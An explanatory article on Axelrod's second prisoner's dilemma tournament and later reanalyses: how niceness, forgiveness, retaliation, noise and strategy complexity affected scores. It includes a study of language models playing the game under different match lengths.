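In his article on the first tournament, Axelrod advised players to be nice, to forgive, and to be optimistic that the other player would respond to good treatment. He also urged them to consider the echo of further defections that one defection could set off, as in the game between Joss and Tit for Tat. Retaliation was not yet one of his main lessons. Entrants in his second tournament could act on this advice.

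### The second tournament

Everyone who entered the second tournament had Axelrod's analysis of the first and knew that the others had it too. Axelrod received 62 entries from six countries, largely by advertising in journals for users of small computers, and added Random again. The entrants ranged from a ten-year-old hobbyist to professors of physics and evolutionary biology.

Entrants did not know when a match would end. The rules gave each move a 0.346 per cent chance of being the last, which makes the median match 200 moves long. In practice, Axelrod drew five lengths in advance and used them for every pair. They averaged 151 moves, so two programs that always cooperated with each other scored an average of 453 points each per match.

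The rules allowed anyone to submit any program, including one written by somebody else, but only Anatol Rapoport submitted Tit for Tat. It won again, averaging 434.7 points to 433.9 for Danny Champion's entry. The field did better than in the first tournament, averaging 2.60 points per move instead of 2.10.

Tit for Tat's lead of less than one point could easily have been luck. Knight and colleagues reran the tournament 25,000 times with the surviving code, and Tit for Tat won about 63 per cent of the reruns. Otto Borufsen's entry, third in 1980, won 31 per cent. Champion's entry fell to twelfth place. Knight and colleagues corrected a bug in its code that let a count carry over from one match to the next, but they could not tell whether the bug had affected the original result.

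Axelrod also tested the result by changing how much different entries counted. He found that a program's scores against just five of the entries explained 96 per cent of the variation in overall averages. He treated each of the five as the representative of a larger group and calculated the results of six hypothetical tournaments. In each, he gave five times as much weight to one of the groups or to the part of the scores that none of them explained. Tit for Tat won five of the six and came second in the other to Robert Leyland's entry, which had come 49th in the real tournament. Leyland's program cooperated at first and then tested how much it could get away with. Because these variants only reweighted the existing entries, they could not show how Tit for Tat would do against new ones.

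### Be nice

Nice strategies still tended to score higher in the second tournament, though the split was less clean than in the first. Of the 62 entries, 39 were nice. All but one of the top fifteen were nice, and all but one of the bottom fifteen were not. Niceness and score were strongly correlated, at 0.58.

Paul Harrington's entry, which came eighth, was the exception near the top. It was a version of Tit for Tat that defected on move 37 and then more and more often, unless the other player retaliated at once. Axelrod simulated a series of future tournaments in which each program's share of the field grew or shrank according to its score. The share of Harrington's entry grew for about 200 generations, but it depended on weak programs that it could exploit, and it declined as they disappeared. By generation 1,000 it had died out, while Tit for Tat was the most common program and still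 growing faster than any other.

*Axelrod's Round-Robin Contest in a Classroom Setting* (Yamamoto, 2024) describes a repeat of the first tournament with programs written by students at Waseda University in Japan, many of them beginners at programming. Eleven student programs played against one another, Tit for Tat and Random. The six nice programs took the top six places, but Tit for Tat came fifth. The contest supports Axelrod's advice to be nice better than it supports Tit for Tat itself. However, the students had read his book, so their ideas were not wholly independent of his.

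Axelrod limited this advice to long relationships. If two players are unlikely to meet again, defecting at once earns more points. Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025), in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, varied the length of the match in seven tournaments that included language models. Most began with two copies each of ten simple rules, an OpenAI model and a Google model. They used Axelrod's payoffs, told the models how likely the match was to end after each move, and gave higher-scoring players more copies over five phases. When the chance of ending was 10 per cent, the newer models cooperated on more than 85 per cent of moves and both survived, although a program that used Bayes' theorem to guess its opponent's strategy spread furthest. When the chance was 75 per cent, Google's model cooperated on only 2 per cent of moves and ended with 16 of the 24 copies. OpenAI's model cooperated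 on 96 per cent and died out, as did Tit for Tat. These results fit the expected payoffs, since constant defection against Tit for Tat in such a short match earns 5.33 points on average and cooperation earns 4. Payne and Alloui-Cros ran each condition only once, with models that are now old, so their results are better evidence about match length than about how current models play.

### Be forgiving and optimistic

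Part of Axelrod's case for forgiveness was that Friedman's program, which never forgives, did badly among the nice entries of the first tournament. This is weak evidence, because without Downing and Graaskamp it would have finished above Tit for Tat. His better evidence came from three programs that nobody had entered. Each would have beaten Tit for Tat's 504 points in the first tournament:

- **Tit for Two Tats** would have scored 532. It defects only after the other player has defected twice in a row. Axelrod had sent it to the entrants as a sample program, so anyone could have won by mailing it back.
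- **Look Ahead**, the winner of the preliminary tournament, would have scored 520.
- **A revised Downing**, with more optimistic starting estimates, would have scored 542.

Tit for Two Tats ignores a single defection and so avoids most echoes. It would have lost 3 points each time Joss randomly defected, but few of those defections would have led to repeated retaliation. Axelrod concluded that even experts undervalued forgiveness, and he warned against assuming that an eye for an eye is always the best policy.

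The revised Downing shows the value of optimism. In the first tournament, players who cooperated on the first move got cooperation in return 83 per cent of the time, compared with 29 per cent for those who defected. The original program set both figures at 50 per cent. With the true figures, its formula gives an expected 2.49 points per move for cooperating and 2.16 for defecting, so it would have opened with cooperation.

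Both ideas did much worse in the second tournament. The evolutionary biologist John Maynard Smith entered Tit for Two Tats, which came 24th. Downing and one other person each entered the revised Downing rule, and the two entries came 38th and 40th.

Optimism did better at Waseda, where a variant of Downing that opened with cooperation won with an average of 538 points to Tit for Tat's 491. Much of its advantage came from exploiting Random and two student programs that behaved rather like Random. One opponent exploited the variant, by 673 points to 385, but it still finished first.

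### Be ready to retaliate

Some entrants had read Axelrod's advice and planned to take advantage of anyone who followed it. David Gladstein's entry, which Axelrod calls Tester, defects on the first move to see what happens. If the other player ever defects, Tester apologises by cooperating and then plays Tit for Tat. Otherwise it cooperates twice and then defects on every other move. The following reconstruction, for a match of 151 moves, shows how much the reply mattered:

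| Moves | Tit for Tat | Tester | Tit for Two Tats | Tester |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | cooperates | defects | cooperates | defects |
| 2 | defects | cooperates | cooperates | cooperates |
| 3 | cooperates | cooperates | cooperates | cooperates |
| 4–151 | cooperates | cooperates | cooperates | defects every other move |
| Score | 452 | 452 | 228 | 603 |

Tit for Tat defected immediately and lost only 1 point compared with full cooperation. Tit for Two Tats never retaliated, because Tester never defected twice in a row. Over the five actual match lengths, this pattern gives Tit for Two Tats an average of 227.4 points, which matches Axelrod's results.

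The revised Downing entries got the same score. Tester cooperated just over half the time, and they calculated that continuing to cooperate was the best response. Since they never defected, their calculations never reflected that a single defection would have made Tester back down.

Craig Feathers's entry, Tranquilizer, waited longer, usually cooperating for the first one or two dozen moves before trying a defection. If the other player did not retaliate, it defected more often. As long as it was averaging at least 2.25 points per move, it avoided defecting twice in a row or on more than a quarter of moves.

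Tit for Two Tats finished about 27 points per match behind Tit for Tat, or some 1,700 points over 63 matches. Tester and Tranquilizer directly caused only about 280 points of that difference. The rest came from other opponents, so Tester is best seen as a clear example of a wider problem.

Exploiting forgiving players did not lead to a high rank either. Tranquilizer came 27th and Tester 46th, because their defections also provoked fights with less forgiving programs, which lost them points. But the two did lower the scores of programs that were slow to respond to defection, and this changed Axelrod's advice. In *More Effective Choice in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, Axelrod (1980) still recommends being nice and somewhat forgiving, but now stresses "the importance of being provocable". He later wrote that this was one of his biggest surprises, because he had begun the project believing that people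 should be slow to anger.

In his 1984 book, Axelrod reduced the lessons of both tournaments to four pieces of advice:

1. Do not envy the other player's score.
2. Be nice.
3. Answer cooperation with cooperation and defection with defection.
4. Avoid strategies that are too clever.

The third lesson combines forgiveness with retaliation. Axelrod thought that answering each defection with about one defection would work well in most settings, but he did not claim that exactly one is always best. More forgiveness helps when the main danger is an endless fight, and less forgiveness helps when the main danger is exploitation.

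### When moves go wrong

In both tournaments, every program had accurate information about its opponent's moves and never made a move by mistake. Tit for Tat has a serious weakness when there is noise, a small chance that a move is carried out or perceived wrongly. If one of two Tit for Tat players defects by accident, the two take turns defecting until another error occurs. That second error is as likely to produce mutual defection as to restore cooperation. If 1 per cent of moves go wrong, the players average about 490 points each over 200 moves, instead of the 600 they would score without errors. In a very long match they average 2.25 points per move, the same as two copies of Random, however rare the errors are.

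Axelrod had tried this with the first tournament's programs, giving each move a 1 per cent chance of being misperceived. To his surprise, Tit for Tat still came first. It got into long echoes of retaliation, but a later misperception could end them. Many less forgiving programs got stuck more permanently. But he wrote in 1984 that Tit for Tat was not forgiving enough in this respect, and suggested answering a provocation with slightly less than the original offence. He acknowledged the flaw again in 2012.

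Two modified rules address it:

- **Generous Tit for Tat** sometimes cooperates after the other player defects. If it forgives 10 per cent of defections, an echo between two such players lasts about ten moves on average.
- **Contrite Tit for Tat** does not retaliate when the other player is punishing its own accidental defection. The dispute therefore ends after one punishment. This works when a player knows that it made the wrong move, but not when the other player misperceived a correct one, because then neither thinks it is at fault.

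The second tournament's programs gave a different result from the first's. When Knight and colleagues made 1 per cent of moves go wrong, Tit for Tat lost its lead and finished below tenth place. The average cooperation rate fell from 75 to 65 per cent. The new winner cooperated on 61 per cent of moves and Tit for Tat on 70 per cent. Borufsen's entry, which came tenth, plays much like Tit for Tat but can escape both alternating and mutual defection, so it could recover from an error without waiting for another one. Knight and colleagues caution that the comparison is somewhat unfair to the original entrants, many of whom would probably have added ways to correct errors if the rules had included errors.

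Generosity can also help without noise. Knight and colleagues added the programs from a later tournament by Alexander Stewart and Joshua Plotkin to those from Axelrod's second tournament. A generous strategy related to Tit for Tat won, Borufsen's entry came second, and a version of Generous Tit for Tat that forgives a third of defections came third, just ahead of Tit for Tat itself.

### Envy and cleverness

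The warning against cleverness had mixed support from the start. Many complicated programs did badly because they misjudged their opponents or looked random to them, and Axelrod argued that Tit for Tat gained from being easy to understand. But two of the three programs that would have won the first tournament, Look Ahead and the revised Downing, were more sophisticated than Tit for Tat. In the second tournament, short programs did no better on average than long ones. Borufsen's entry, which won nearly a third of the reruns, had 77 statements, compared with 5 for Tit for Tat.

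Adding a few newer strategies to the second tournament usually didn't stop Tit for Tat from winning. Knight and colleagues took 209 strategies from the Axelrod-Python library and added them one, two, three or four at a time, in every possible combination. Tit for Tat won between 61 and 85 per cent of these enlarged tournaments, depending on how many strategies they added. They attribute this to the original entrants, many of whom knew about Tit for Tat's success and had designed programs to resemble it or cooperate with it.

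The result changed when they added all 209 at once, for a field of 272. Tit for Tat did not make the top 16. Eleven of those places went to strategies trained by computer through trial and error rather than designed by hand. The winner averaged 2.80 points per move. Borufsen's entry, the best of the originals, came 16th with 2.74.

The leaders cooperated with one another but exploited weaker opponents. In 1984 Axelrod had written that no entry in the second tournament managed to exploit weak opponents without losing too many points against the others. The trained strategies did, but they probably had an advantage that Axelrod's entrants lacked, since they had likely trained against many of the same opponents.

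Knight and colleagues conclude that these strategies fit a revised list of principles from later research better than they fit Axelrod's. Niceness remains good advice when there is no noise or when matches are long. Reciprocity also remains good advice, but players should retaliate readily in short matches and be more generous when errors occur. Axelrod's advice against being envious or too clever does not hold in this field. Under the revised principles, players should be "a little envious" and may be clever. They should also adjust how much they cooperate to the average level of cooperation around them.

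A little envy here means being willing to come out slightly ahead of an opponent, which Tit for Tat can never do, but not trying to win every match, as Joss and Feld in effect did. The winner of the 272-program tournament cooperated on 76 per cent of its moves, compared with 63 per cent for the whole field.

Some of the more complicated programs from 1980 did even better with noise. In the large field, the best of Axelrod's original entries came fifth when 1 per cent of moves went wrong and third when 5 per cent did. Knight and colleagues suggest that such programs were too elaborate for the cooperative, error-free tournament they were written for.
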